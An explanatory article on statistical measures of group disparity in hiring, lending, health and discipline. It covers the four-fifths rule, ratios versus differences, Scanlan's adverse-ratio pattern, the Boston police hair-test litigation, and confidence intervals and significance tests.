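Raghavan and Kim write that it is hard to assess the rule's verdict in either case without knowing more about the selection procedure and the type of job. They add that it is "not at all obvious" that the more selective process is the more serious threat to equal opportunity, but they do not conclude that the rule has the two cases the wrong way round.

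The job matters because if the selective process fills training posts that lead to a whole profession, cutting one group's chance by a quarter may do lasting harm. The procedure matters because people often go through a selective one many times. Suppose an applicant applies to 50 employers who all hire at the selective rates and decide independently. The chance of at least one offer is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%, for a white applicant, and 1 − 0.985^50, or 53%, for a Black applicant. The gap grows from half a point per application to nearly 11 points over the job search, while the ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.83. The same hiring process therefore fails the four-fifths rule if an analyst counts applications but passes if the analyst counts job searches, because getting at least one offer is a common outcome.

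The lenient process could also be better or worse than its ratio suggests. Rejecting 27% of Black applicants and 10% of white applicants would be alarming if the decisions were based on interviewers' impressions, and easier to defend if they were based on a short test of something the job plainly requires.

### A simulation with a known amount of discrimination

Real datasets cannot show which measure gives the right answer, because nobody knows how much discrimination they contain. Žliobaitė therefore generated artificial data with a chosen amount, in these steps:

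1. A program gives each of 10,000 simulated people a random score between 0 and 1 and assigns them at random to the privileged or unprivileged group. At this point the groups differ only by chance.
2. To plant discrimination of, say, 10%, the program picks 10% of the people at random and ranks them by score. It then redistributes the group labels among them, so that the highest scores belong to the privileged group and the lowest to the unprivileged group.
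3. The program turns the scores into yes-or-no outcomes, with the dividing line placed to give the desired overall rate of positive outcomes.

Žliobaitė varied the planted discrimination from −100% to 100%, where a negative value favours the unprivileged group. She also varied the overall positive rate and the unprivileged group's share of the population, and averaged 100 runs for each setting. An ideal measure would respond only to the planted discrimination.

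The simulation tested three ratios. The impact ratio is the disparity ratio. Elift divides by the overall rate instead of the privileged group's rate. The odds ratio compares odds, p / (1 − p), instead of rates. The impact ratio and the odds ratio were very sensitive to both the overall positive rate and the sizes of the groups. Elift was more stable, but it could still greatly exaggerate discrimination when the overall rate was 10% or 90%. All three changed very rapidly when the positive rate was low. With a positive rate of 10% and an unprivileged group making up 90% of the population, they indicated high discrimination when the data contained almost none.

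In that last case, suppose there are 1,000 people, 900 unprivileged and 100 privileged, and 100 of the 1,000 get the positive outcome. Without discrimination, 90 of those 100 would be unprivileged and 10 privileged. Discrimination of 10% affects 100 people, about 90 unprivileged and 10 privileged. These 100 people have about 10 positive outcomes between them, and all 10 go to the privileged members. Among the other 900 people, each group still succeeds at a rate of 10%. In total, 81 of the 900 unprivileged people succeed (9%), as do 19 of the 100 privileged people (19%). The impact ratio is 0.47 and the odds ratio is 0.42, while elift for the unprivileged group is 0.90.

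Repeating the calculation for other settings, always with 10% planted discrimination, gives these expected impact ratios, with the rate difference in brackets:

| Unprivileged share of the population | Overall positive rate 10% | Overall positive rate 50% | Overall positive rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.89 (1.1 points) | 0.89 (5.6 points) | 0.89 (10 points) |
| 50% | 0.82 (2 points) | 0.82 (10 points) | 0.98 (2 points) |
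| 90% | 0.47 (10 points) | 0.90 (5.6 points) | 0.99 (1.1 points) |

When the unprivileged group is 90% of the population, the ratio falls from 0.99 to 0.47 as the outcome becomes rarer, although the planted discrimination never changes. This supports Žliobaitė's warning. But when the unprivileged group is 10% of the population, the ratio stays at 0.89, while the difference changes by a factor of nine. Small minorities are common in practice, and for them the ratio does better on this test than the difference.

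Žliobaitė also found that the plain difference between the groups' rates is misleading when the data are unbalanced. When 90% of people receive the positive outcome and 90% belong to the unprivileged group, the difference stays close to zero even if the discrimination planted in the data is close to 100%. She therefore preferred a normalised difference, which divides the gap by the largest gap possible at the given overall rate and recovers the planted level by construction.

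The simulation also depends on treating two cases as equally discriminatory when the program sorted the same share of people's labels by score. In the worked case, that share is only 10%, yet privileged people end up more than twice as likely to succeed. Someone who cares about each applicant's chances could reasonably call that a large disparity, which the ratio of 0.47 would not exaggerate.

Žliobaitė also objects that ratios are asymmetric, because they can fall from one only as far as zero but can rise above one without limit. This causes problems when analysts average or plot many results, and the standard remedy is to take logarithms. *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2024), a chapter of the handbook of the medical review organisation Cochrane, gives the example of the ratios 0.5 and 2. These are opposites, yet their average is 1.25.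 Their logarithms, −0.69 and 0.69, average to zero, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.

Žliobaitė concluded that ratios are much harder to interpret correctly than differences and advised against using them. Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) followed this advice in *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*. They chose differences because these always lie between −1 and 1, cause fewer problems with division by zero and are easier to interpret. When an outcome is rare, however, the difference is always close to zero.

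### Why epidemiologists keep the ratio

The difference between two groups' rates can never be larger than the privileged group's rate. If an agency investigated only gaps of more than five percentage points, it would never investigate an employer that hires 2% of white applicants, even if that employer rejected every Black applicant. The four-fifths rule, which limits the ratio instead, has a similar weakness at high rates, because it cannot flag a disparity when the unprivileged group's rate is 80% or more.

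Many medical outcomes are of this kind, and the objection that a difference ignores the baseline applies to them too. Higgins and colleagues note that an increase in risk from 58% to 60% may be clinically trivial, while one from 1% to 3% may be important.

Epidemiologists also use ratios to judge whether an association is causal, a practice shaped largely by the dispute over smoking. In the 1950s the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that some inherited trait might cause both smoking and lung cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues replied with a mathematical argument that if a hidden trait explains the whole association, it must be more common among smokers than non-smokers by a factor larger than the ratio of their cancer rates. *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* (Zwahlen, 2009) gives that ratio as about 9 for smokers and 60 for heavy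 smokers, and nobody could name a trait 60 times as common among heavy smokers as among non-smokers.

Poole, in *On the Origin of Risk Relativism*, accepts this argument but denies that it favours ratios in general. Cornfield and his colleagues overlooked a matching result for differences, which requires the trait's prevalence to differ between the two groups by more percentage points than the disease risk does. Which result is more useful depends on how common the outcome is.

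The scholarship and the bank account from the opening examples both have a ratio of 0.5, with success rates of 1% and 2% for the scholarship and 45% and 90% for the account. Suppose somebody claims that good school grades fully explain the scholarship gap, and that 60% of privileged and 40% of unprivileged applicants have them. Good grades are then only 1.5 times as common in the privileged group, which is less than the required factor of two, so they cannot be the whole explanation. The test based on differences does not rule out the claim, because it only requires the two figures to be more than one point apart, and they are 20 points apart.

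Suppose someone claims that steady income explains the gap in bank accounts, and that 60% of privileged and 25% of unprivileged applicants have a steady income. The first rate is 2.4 times the second, so the ratio test cannot exclude this explanation. But the difference test excludes it, because the two rates differ by only 35 points and the gap in accounts is 45 points.

Poole gives a real case in which relying on the ratio may have done harm. In a study of American men, smokers died of coronary artery disease at 1.7 times the rate of non-smokers. Another study had found that 2.0% of smokers and 0.8% of non-smokers very often felt like smashing things for no good reason. The trait was 2.6 times as common among smokers, so by the ratio test bad temper might have explained the heart deaths. The difference test narrowly rules it out. Smokers' risk of dying of coronary disease during the study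 was 1.3 percentage points higher, but the trait's prevalence was only 1.2 points higher, so bad temper could not have produced the whole gap even if it had killed everyone who had it. Poole conjectures that neglect of the difference test delayed agreement that smoking causes coronary disease, which the Surgeon General did not state without qualification until 1979.

The same study shows that ranking harms by ratio can hide which one accounts for more excess deaths. Smokers died of lung cancer at nearly 11 times the rate of non-smokers, a far higher ratio than for coronary disease. Yet the excess was 94 deaths per 100,000 person-years for lung cancer and 363 for coronary disease, because non-smokers died of coronary disease far more often than of lung cancer.

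Recording errors can also change the ratio substantially when an outcome is rare. Poole gives an example with true rates of 2% and 1%, the same as for the scholarship. If clerks wrongly record 2% of the unsuccessful applicants in each group as winners, the recorded rates become 3.96% and 2.98%. The disparity ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.75, but the difference only falls from 1 point to 0.98. Cornfield and his colleagues had listed this sensitivity as an advantage of the ratio. Poole replies that a measure that stays nearly right despite the errors ought to be better.

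Medical researchers also like ratios because they often want to apply a result to patients with a different level of risk. Higgins and colleagues point out that if a drug lowers risk by ten percentage points in a trial, the same reduction would give patients with a 7% risk an impossible risk of −3%, whereas halving the risk gives a possible result for any patient. Cochrane's training slides warn that the difference can vary more with baseline risk. However, *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes of the risk difference, relative risk* (Zhao, Slate and colleagues, 2022) notes that although researchers often consider differences less consistent than ratios across studies, others have challenged the arguments for this view. The reasoning also applies poorly to hiring or lending. A drug may plausibly act similarly on different patients, but there is no comparable reason to expect two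 employers to disadvantage a group by the same proportion.

The case for ratios is therefore strongest for rare outcomes, so Higgins and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, calculating the ratio for whichever of the two outcomes is less common. For Raghavan and Kim's selective employer, the less common outcome is hiring, and the ratio remains 0.75. For the lenient employer, it is rejection, which happens to 27% of Black applicants and 10% of white applicants. The ratio of rejection rates is 2.7, a much clearer sign of trouble than the ratio of hiring rates, which is 0.81 and passes the four-fifths rule.

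## Why can a disparity shrink by one count and grow by another?

Every acceptance rate has a matching rejection rate, so an analyst can calculate two ratios from the same decisions, and these can move in opposite directions. If an employer lowers the pass mark on a test and everyone's scores stay the same, the ratio of the two groups' pass rates usually moves closer to 1, while the ratio of their failure rates moves further from 1. The disparity has then shrunk as measured by passes but grown as measured by failures.

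### Two ratios from one gap

With u and p again standing for the unprivileged and privileged groups' acceptance rates, the disparity ratio R is u / p. The adverse ratio A uses the rejection rates instead:

A = (1 − u) / (1 − p)

For the employer who shortlisted 30% of women and 60% of men, R is 0.5 and A is 70 / 40, or 1.75, not the 2 that inverting R would give. Both ratios depend on the same gap D, but they divide it by different numbers:

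1 − R = D / p

A − 1 = D / (1 − p)

When the privileged group's acceptance rate, p, is 90%, its rejection rate is 10%, so the adverse ratio is nine times as far from one as the disparity ratio. A disparity ratio of 0.8 then corresponds to an adverse ratio of 2.8, compared with 1.2 if p is 50% and 1.02 if p is 10%.

The odds ratio does invert when the outcome switches from shortlisting to rejection. The women's odds of being shortlisted are 0.29 times the men's, and their odds of rejection are 1 / 0.29, or 3.5, times the men's.

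### One test and four pass marks

Scanlan (2013), in *Measuring Health and Healthcare Disparities*, uses an imaginary test to show how the two ratios move. The model has three parts:

1. Everybody takes the same test. Each group's scores follow a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, and both curves have the same spread, or standard deviation.
2. The privileged group's average is half a standard deviation higher. The groups still overlap heavily, and about 31% of the unprivileged group score above the privileged group's average.
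3. The employer sets one pass mark for everybody.

Suppose the employer wants 80% of the privileged group to pass. In a normal distribution, 80% of scores lie above a point 0.84 standard deviations below the average, so the employer sets the mark there. The unprivileged group's average is half a standard deviation lower, only 0.34 standard deviations above the mark, so 63% of that group pass. In general, if the mark is m standard deviations below the privileged group's average, then p = Φ(m) and u = Φ(m − 0.5), where Φ(m) is the share of a normal distribution below the point m standard deviations above its average.

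Moving the mark gives these results, with the ratios calculated from unrounded rates:

| Privileged group passing | Unprivileged group passing | Disparity ratio | Adverse ratio | Rate difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 87% | 0.92 | 2.5 | 8 points |
| 80% | 63% | 0.79 | 1.8 | 17 points |
| 50% | 31% | 0.62 | 1.4 | 19 points |
| 10% | 4% | 0.37 | 1.07 | 6 points |

As an employer lowers the pass mark, moving up the table, the disparity ratio gets closer to one and the adverse ratio gets further from one. The rate difference rises and then falls. The odds ratio changes less, and is nearest to one in the row where half the privileged group pass. Which pass mark produces the smallest disparity therefore depends on the measure, even though the distance between the groups' scores is the same throughout.

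This test meets the four-fifths rule only if the mark lets through at least about 81% of the privileged group.

Suppose 1,000 people from each group take the test, and the employer lowers the pass mark so that 95% of the privileged group pass instead of 80%. Another 150 privileged people and 240 unprivileged people now pass, which is 1.6 unprivileged people for each privileged one. Among those who had already passed, the ratio was only 0.79, so adding the new passers raises it to 0.92, closer to 1. Among those who had failed, the ratio was 1.83. Removing a group with a lower ratio of 1.6 raises it to 2.5, further from 1.

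As a result, the unprivileged group's share of passes rises from 44% to 48%, and its share of failures from 65% to 72%. A newspaper could accurately report either change.

### Scanlan's claim and his charge against regulators

James Scanlan, a Washington lawyer who specialises in the statistics of employment discrimination, has argued since 1987 that this pattern appears in nearly all data on group differences. In *Race and Mortality Revisited*, Scanlan (2014) writes that as an outcome becomes rarer, the relative difference between two groups in experiencing it tends to grow, while the relative difference in avoiding it tends to shrink. He concludes that analysts cannot tell from either ratio whether the forces behind a disparity have grown or weakened without allowing for how common the outcome is.

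His income data are good evidence because he can move the cutoff through real distributions without assuming a bell curve. In 2004, 31.0% of Black Americans and 14.9% of white Americans had incomes below 125% of the official poverty line. The figures for incomes below 75% of the poverty line were 17.8% and 7.2%. Lowering the cutoff therefore raises the adverse ratio from 2.1 to 2.5, but brings the disparity ratio for staying above it closer to 1, from 0.81 to 0.89.

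Mortality data show the same pattern over time. Schield reports in *Statistical Literacy* that infant mortality fell for both Black and white Americans between 1983 and 1997. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate rose from 2.0 to 2.4, but the ratio of the survival rates moved slightly closer to one, from 0.990 to 0.992. This is weaker evidence than the income data, where only the cutoff changed, because the causes of infant death may have changed differently for the two groups over those 14 years.

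Scanlan's main complaint is about federal agencies. Officials had long regarded lower pass marks on employment tests as a way to reduce racial impact, and lowering them does reduce the disparity in pass rates. Regulators worried about large racial differences in mortgage rejection rates then similarly encouraged lenders to relax their criteria, but kept judging them by the ratio of rejection rates. According to Scanlan, lenders who followed this advice tended to look worse on that measure and were more likely to face a discrimination suit.

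He makes the same argument about subprime loans, which carry worse terms than prime loans. Countrywide and Wells Fargo settled lending cases for $335 million and $175 million in the early 2010s, and the complaints faulted both companies for policies that failed to keep the share of subprime loans low. If a lender makes fewer subprime loans, those it still makes will tend to go to the riskiest borrowers, and the ratio between the groups' subprime rates will tend to rise.

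Schools offer more direct evidence. In January 2014 the Departments of Education and Justice urged schools to suspend and expel fewer students, partly to reduce racial differences. Two months later they published figures on students suspended more than once in a year. In preschool, where this is very rare, the rates were 0.67% for Black children and 0.15% for white children, an adverse ratio of more than 4. From kindergarten through high school the rates were 6.72% and 2.23%, a ratio of 3. The preschool ratio caused alarm, but the disparity ratio for avoiding repeated suspension was closer to 1 in preschool (0.99) than in the later years (0.95).

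Scanlan's charge is persuasive where relaxing a standard works like lowering a pass mark. He shows less about what happened at particular lenders, writing only that those who relaxed their criteria "presumably" narrowed the relative difference in approvals.

### When the pattern holds

Let b be the increase in the unprivileged group's pass rate divided by the increase in the privileged group's. When both pass rates rise, the disparity ratio rises if b is greater than its old value, R, and the adverse ratio rises if b is less than its old value, A. In the worked example, b is 1.6, R is 0.79 and A is 1.83, so the two ratios move as Scanlan describes.

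Other changes can break the pattern in either direction. Suppose a school suspends 60 of 1,000 Black students and 15 of 1,000 white students, an adverse ratio of 4. Talking back was the reason for 40 of the Black students' suspensions and 5 of the white students'. If the school stops suspending students for talking back, the numbers suspended fall to 20 and 10, and the adverse ratio falls to 2. The disparity ratio also improves, from 0.95 to 0.99. Here b is 40 / 5, or 8, which is above both ratios. The agencies' advice would work as intended if most of the suspensions that schools gave up were of this kind.

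Schield describes how the public schools of St. Paul, Minnesota, narrowed the range of behaviour that led to suspension and trained teachers in racial equity. Suspension rates fell by 37% for Black students and 44% for white students, and the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate rose from 6.2 to 7.6. (Cuts of those sizes would raise the ratio only to about 7.0, but it would still rise.) In this one district, the ratio rose even though officials had tried to remove the suspect categories of behaviour.

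Both ratios can also worsen together. Schield works through cases in which the unprivileged group's failure rate falls by a quarter and the privileged group's falls by varying amounts. For example, suppose the failure rates start at 60% and 40%, and the unprivileged rate falls to 45%. If the privileged rate falls to 26%, the disparity ratio improves from 0.67 to 0.74 and the adverse ratio rises from 1.5 to 1.7, as Scanlan would expect. If the privileged rate falls to 10%, the disparity ratio worsens from 0.67 to 0.61 and the adverse ratio rises from 1.5 to 4.5.

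Thomas and Hettmansperger (2017) prove in *Risk ratios and Scanlan's HRX* that a condition called a monotone likelihood ratio guarantees the pattern for a single test with a movable mark. The condition is that the share of the unprivileged group with a given score, divided by the share of the privileged group with that score, never rises as scores go up. When it holds, lowering the mark never lowers either ratio.

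R is the average of the quotient over the privileged people who pass, and A is its average over the privileged people who fail. Lowering the mark moves the people just below it from the failures to the passes. Their quotient is at least as high as that of anyone who had already passed, so adding them to the passes raises R. It is also no higher than that of anyone who still fails, so removing them from the failures raises A too.

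In the cut-off model, the quotient falls by 39% with each additional standard deviation of score, so the condition holds at every mark. Two normal distributions with different averages show the pattern at all possible marks if and only if they have equal spread. The condition also holds for several other distributions, such as the uniform, logistic and exponential, when one group's scores are the other's plus a constant. It fails for some distributions with heavier tails, including the t and Pareto distributions.

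Even a small difference in spread can make both ratios worsen when the pass mark is lowered. Thomas and Hettmansperger give an example in which the privileged group has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the unprivileged group has an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1.1. At a mark of 1.5, which is one standard deviation above each group's average, about 16% of both groups pass and both ratios are 1. If the employer lowers the mark to 0.5, 50% of the privileged group and 46% of the unprivileged group pass. The disparity ratio worsens to 0.93 and the adverse ratio to 1.07. The unprivileged group's wider spread gives it more high scorers, which makes up for its lower average at the higher mark but not at the lower one.

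Thomas and Hettmansperger therefore say the pattern is not robust in general, though they find that it often holds over the range of marks people actually use. Their best real example is the SAT reading test. In their 2014 figures, white students averaged 531 and African American students 429, with nearly equal standard deviations of 100 and 103. If the scores are normally distributed, lowering a cut-off from 600 to 400 raises the disparity ratio from 0.20 to 0.68 and the adverse ratio from about 1.3 to 4.1. Scores among the applicants to any one college might be distributed quite differently, since students tend to apply where they expect to get in.

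### The reply from health researchers

In *Variations in relative health inequalities*, Eikemo, Skalická and Avendano (2009) tested how far Scanlan's pattern explains health disparities between people with more and less education. Across age groups in ten European populations, the mortality ratio was lower where overall mortality was higher, but the correlation was about −0.4, so overall mortality accounted for only about a sixth of the variation in the ratio. For self-reported poor health in 23 countries, the correlation was −0.22, and it disappeared among populations in which fewer than half of people reported poor health.

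Houweling and colleagues ranked 43 countries by the ratio between rich and poor, once for the favourable outcome and once for the adverse one. The two rankings tended to run in opposite directions for skilled attendance at birth (correlation −0.47), were unrelated for antenatal care (−0.02), and tended to agree for immunisation (0.40) and child mortality (0.32). If the overall rate alone determined the ratios, the rankings would be opposites for all four.

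These results are evidence against the idea that adverse ratios are almost bound to rise as an outcome becomes rarer. They are weaker evidence against Scanlan's narrower claim. He accepts that the pattern will not appear in every comparison, because the underlying distance between groups also varies, and he thinks the exceptions are what is worth studying. Eikemo and colleagues advise reading ratios together with overall rates and rate differences.

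The deeper disagreement is about whether there is a single right answer. Scanlan imagines four employers whose hiring rates all come from the same half-standard-deviation gap between two groups' underlying distributions. The employers rank in a different order depending on whether they are compared by ratios of hiring rates, ratios of rejection rates, rate differences or odds ratios. He thinks it is absurd to say that one employer is more likely to be biased in selecting people and another in rejecting them, since every selection is also a decision not to reject. He thinks a sound measure would give all four employers the same value, and he proposes one based on the distance between the distributions.

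Houweling and colleagues argue that the favourable and adverse versions of an outcome describe different aspects of reality, and that relative and absolute measures can both be meaningful if the reader knows the overall level. In both Malawi and Peru, for instance, a skilled attendant was present at roughly 55% of births. The gap between richer and poorer women was 23 percentage points in Malawi and 60 in Peru, so Malawi was clearly doing better.

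In a vaccination study that Scanlan discusses, the hepatitis B vaccination rate among ninth-graders rose from 46% to 89% for white students and from 32% to 84% for Black students after schools began to require the vaccine. A nurse planning a catch-up clinic needs to know who is still unvaccinated, and Black students went from 1.26 to 1.45 times as likely as white students to be unvaccinated. An official who wants to know how many Black students are missing out because of the disparity needs the rate difference, which fell from 14 percentage points to 5. Neither is asking how strong the forces behind the disparity are.

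Scanlan is right that a question about causes can't have two answers depending on which outcome the analyst counts. But many people who use these figures want to know about consequences, and for them the health researchers' reply is a good one. Neither side defends choosing one ratio by habit. In 2005 experts at the US National Center for Health Statistics recommended using adverse outcomes for every disparity, for the sake of consistency. Between 1990 and 1998, the share of women over 40 having mammograms rose from 52.7% to 68.0% for non-Hispanic white women and from 45.2% to 60.2% for Hispanic women. The ratio of the Hispanic rate to the white rate rose from 0.86 to 0.89, so the disparity shrank by that measure. But it grew by the recommended measure, because the ratio of the rates of not having mammograms rose from 1.16 to 1.24.

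### A drug test that nearly everyone passed

A federal appeals court considered the choice between the two ratios in a case about the Boston police. Starting in 1999, the department tested officers' hair every year for cocaine and four other kinds of drugs. Officers who tested positive lost their jobs unless they agreed to rehabilitation and an unpaid suspension. Ten Black plaintiffs, most of them former officers, sued under Title VII. They denied using cocaine and argued that the test was prone to false positives with hair types common among Black people. The department's experts disputed this.

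Judge Kayatta (2014), in *Jones v. City of Boston*, gives the cocaine results for officers and cadets from 1999 to 2006:

| Group | Tests | Positive | Positive rate | Negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 4,222 | 55 | 1.30% | 98.70% |
| White | 10,835 | 30 | 0.28% | 99.72% |

The disparity ratio for passing the test is 98.70 / 99.72, or 0.99. The adverse ratio, for testing positive, is 1.30 / 0.28, or 4.7. The rate difference is one percentage point. If Black officers and cadets had tested positive at the white rate, about 12 of them would have tested positive instead of 55.

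Figures like these can arise without an unusually large difference between the groups. In the cut-off model with a gap of half a standard deviation, if 0.28% of the privileged group fail, about 1.15% of the unprivileged group will fail, giving an adverse ratio of about 4. If 20% of the privileged group fail, the same gap gives an adverse ratio of only 1.8.

The department relied on the four-fifths rule. It argued that a disparity with a ratio of 0.99 was too small to matter in practice, even if it was not due to chance. The trial judge largely agreed in 2012. Califano and Kappelman (2012) reported in a law-firm blog post that he required disparities substantial enough to suggest that the test caused them.

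The First Circuit reversed that part of the ruling. It imagined a police department with 500 Black and 1,200 white officers whose new policy leads it to fire 90 Black officers and no white ones. The retention rates are 82% and 100%, a ratio of 0.82. The court thought it plainly wrong that such a policy would pass the four-fifths rule.

The court also pointed out that the rule doesn't specify whether the "selection rate" is the rate at which employees survive a policy or the rate at which the policy singles them out. If it is the firing rate, the rule flags the imagined policy, but it also flags a department that fired one Black officer out of 500 and no white officers, a result the court thought equally wrong. The choice between the two rates would have decided the Boston case, where dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.99 for negative results and 0.21 for positive ones.

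Kayatta acknowledged reasons to consider the size of a disparity: the federal guidelines do so, a tiny disparity is unlikely to conceal deliberate discrimination, and it is hard to show that another practice would shrink an effect that is already small. But the court knew of no generally accepted test of practical significance and doubted that any single number could provide one. The seriousness of the outcome also matters. Labelling police officers as drug users and firing them is more serious than giving them a low mark on one part of a promotion exam.

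The court therefore held that the plaintiffs did not have to prove practical significance to make their initial case. Statistical significance was enough, and over the eight years the difference was far larger than chance would plausibly produce. The court did not choose between 0.99 and 4.7. It called such rival descriptions of the numbers "unhelpful" and wrote that the evidence showed the differences were not random but did not establish that they were large.

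When the case returned to the court, the high pass rate helped the department. Judge Kayatta (2016) wrote that the test was job-related because it reliably confirmed that almost all officers had not recently used the drugs. But he held that a jury could find that the department had refused a less harmful alternative, which was to give random urine tests to anyone whose hair tested positive and punish only those who failed one.

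Unlike lowering a pass mark, this alternative could clear people whose first result was wrong. If it had cleared 40 of the 55 positive results among Black officers and cadets and 15 of the 30 among white ones, the adverse ratio would have fallen from 4.7 to 2.6. The disparity ratio would have improved only slightly, from 0.990 to 0.998.

The city stopped using the hair test in 2021, according to the Associated Press' *Boston pays $2.6M to Black police officers who alleged racial bias* (2023). The case went to a six-day trial in 2018 and settled in 2023 for $2.6 million, according to *Righting a Wrong* (2024) by WilmerHale, which represented the plaintiffs in the later stages. The money went to three Black officers and a cadet who had lost their jobs or been disciplined because of the test.

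## How much of a ratio far from one can be chance?

Even a procedure that treats two groups identically will rarely select them at exactly the same rate, because luck affects who applies and who succeeds. How far luck can move the disparity ratio from one depends mainly on how many people in each group get the favourable outcome. Suppose each group has 500 people. A ratio of 0.5 is weak evidence of a disparity if 5 people succeed in one group and 10 in the other, but strong evidence if 125 and 250 succeed.

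### The standard error of a ratio

A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value when only luck separates them. For the disparity ratio, statisticians often calculate it on a logarithmic scale, where the ratio u / p becomes a difference, ln u − ln p. With n_u people in the unprivileged group and n_p in the privileged group, the formula is:

SE(ln R) = √[ (1 − u) / (n_u × u) + (1 − p) / (n_p × p) ]

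Each fraction measures the chance variation in one group. In the unprivileged group's fraction, the denominator, n_u × u, is the number of people who succeed, so more successes mean a smaller error. The numerator, 1 − u, is close to one when the outcome is rare and close to zero when nearly everybody gets it. For a rare outcome, each fraction is therefore roughly one divided by the group's number of successes, and with that number fixed, the number of applicants hardly matters.

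The fractions come from the standard error of a rate, √(u(1 − u) / n_u). Dividing this by u gives the error as a proportion of the rate, which is what matters for a ratio, and squaring the result gives the first fraction. We add the two fractions because the chance errors in the two groups are independent. *An Epidemiologic Approach for Estimating Risk Reduction and Asymptotic Power* derives an equivalent formula from the counts alone, in which each group contributes 1/(number of successes) − 1/(group size).

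A 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from R × e^(−1.96 × SE) to R × e^(1.96 × SE). If an analyst drew new samples and recalculated the interval many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true ratio.

| | 1% against 2% | 25% against 50% |
|---|---|---|
| People per group | 500 | 500 |
| Successes | 5 and 10 | 125 and 250 |
| Unprivileged group's fraction | 0.99 / 5 = 0.198 | 0.75 / 125 = 0.006 |
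| Privileged group's fraction | 0.98 / 10 = 0.098 | 0.50 / 250 = 0.002 |
| Standard error | √0.296 = 0.544 | √0.008 = 0.089 |
| Ratio | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 95% interval | 0.17 to 1.45 | 0.42 to 0.60 |

The data in the first column are compatible with a severe disadvantage for the unprivileged group, no disparity, or a moderate advantage. Fifteen successes are too few to tell which is true, so the data aren't evidence that the groups have equal chances. To get an interval as narrow as the one in the second column, the analyst would need 18,500 people in each group instead of 500.

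*Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* (2023), a review of methods for lawyers and their consultants, compares the logarithmic interval with a simpler one, the ratio plus or minus 1.96 times its standard error. For rates of 25% and 50%, the simpler method gives 0.41 to 0.59, almost the same as the logarithmic interval. For 1% and 2%, it gives −0.03 to 1.03, even though a ratio of rates can't be negative. The review recommends the simpler method in general but the logarithmic one for small samples.

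The interval still applies when an employer's records cover every applicant, even though no sample was drawn. As Raghavan and Kim point out, any selection process involves some randomness, and a court must decide whether the employer's practice caused the gap. The interval treats this year's applicants and decisions as one of many sets that the same practice could have produced.

### Testing whether there is any gap

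A significance test starts from the assumption that both groups have the same chance of success, and measures how surprising the observed gap would then be. The z-test divides the gap by the standard error it would have under that assumption:

z = D / √[ r(1 − r) × (1 / n_u + 1 / n_p) ]

Here r is the success rate of the two groups combined. If the groups' chances are equal, z falls outside −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time, and a result outside that range is conventionally called significant. For 1% against 2%, z is 1.3, and luck alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 19% of the time. This 19% is the p-value, which is not the probability that luck caused the gap. For 25% against 50%, z is 8.2, and luck is not a plausible explanation.

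In the Boston drug-test case, the ratio is 0.99 for passing and 4.7 for failing. The z-test has the advantage of giving the same answer whichever outcome the analyst counts, and for the Boston figures z is about 7.5.

Sample size affects how strong the evidence is, as Raghavan and Kim illustrate with two firms that both hire 30% of men and 20% of women. The table adds a third firm with 1,000 applicants of each sex.

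| Applicants of each sex | Women and men hired | Ratio | 95% interval | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 and 3 | 0.67 | 0.14 to 3.17 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 20 and 30 | 0.67 | 0.41 to 1.09 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 200 and 300 | 0.67 | 0.57 to 0.78 | 5.2 |

Raghavan and Kim call the disparity "clearly more meaningful" at the firm with 100 applicants of each sex than at the small one. It is, but with a p-value of 0.10 it is still not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A one-sided test, which counts only gaps against women, gives 0.051.

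The z-test relies on an approximation that is inaccurate when the counts are small. Fisher's exact test avoids it by holding the number of hires fixed and counting every way of distributing them among the applicants. The small firm made five hires from 20 applicants, half of them women. If it had chosen at random, it would have hired two or fewer women exactly half the time. It would have hired no women 1.6% of the time, or 3.3% counting the equally extreme result of hiring no men. Hiring no women is the only outcome against women that would be significant at the 5% level. One woman among the five hires would give a ratio of 0.25 and a p-value of 0.30.

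Fisher's test is therefore stricter than it appears, since at this firm a nominal 5% test raises a false alarm only 3.3% of the time. Biddle and Morris (2011), in *Using Lancaster's Mid-P Correction to the Fisher's Exact Test*, discuss a common remedy, counting only half the probability of the result that occurred. A statistics primer from the medical journal BMJ advocates the same correction. For the firm with 100 applicants of each sex, the correction lowers the p-value from 0.14 to 0.11.

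No correction can make up for too little data, however. Collins and Morris (2008) compared several tests in *Testing for adverse impact when sample size is small* and found significance testing of limited value in small samples because it has low power, so it often misses real disparities. An employer with ten applicants of each sex could discriminate heavily for a year without producing a significant result. This is one reason the federal guidelines let agencies look at a longer period when the numbers are small.

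Some lawyers calculate a separate interval for each group's rate and check whether the two overlap. *Statistical Approaches* warns that this shortcut can miss differences that a direct test detects. If a firm hires 45 of 150 men and 30 of 150 women, the intervals are 23% to 37% and 14% to 26%. These overlap, yet z is 2.0 and the gap is significant.

### Why large samples make trivial gaps significant

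The standard error varies inversely with the square root of the sample size, while the size of a real gap doesn't depend on the sample, so any real gap, however small, will become significant with enough data. Suppose a company accepts 50% of men and 49% of women, a ratio of 0.98. With 500 applicants of each sex, this gap is indistinguishable from chance. With about 19,200 of each it becomes significant, and with 100,000 of each, z is 4.5.

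Raghavan and Kim argue that large real-world datasets nearly always contain small, idiosyncratic differences of this kind, which may not warrant legal action. A statistically significant result can thus reflect the sample size as much as the employer's behaviour. The confidence interval is more informative here than the p-value. With 100,000 applicants of each sex, the interval for the ratio runs from 0.97 to 0.99, which shows that there is a gap and that it is small.

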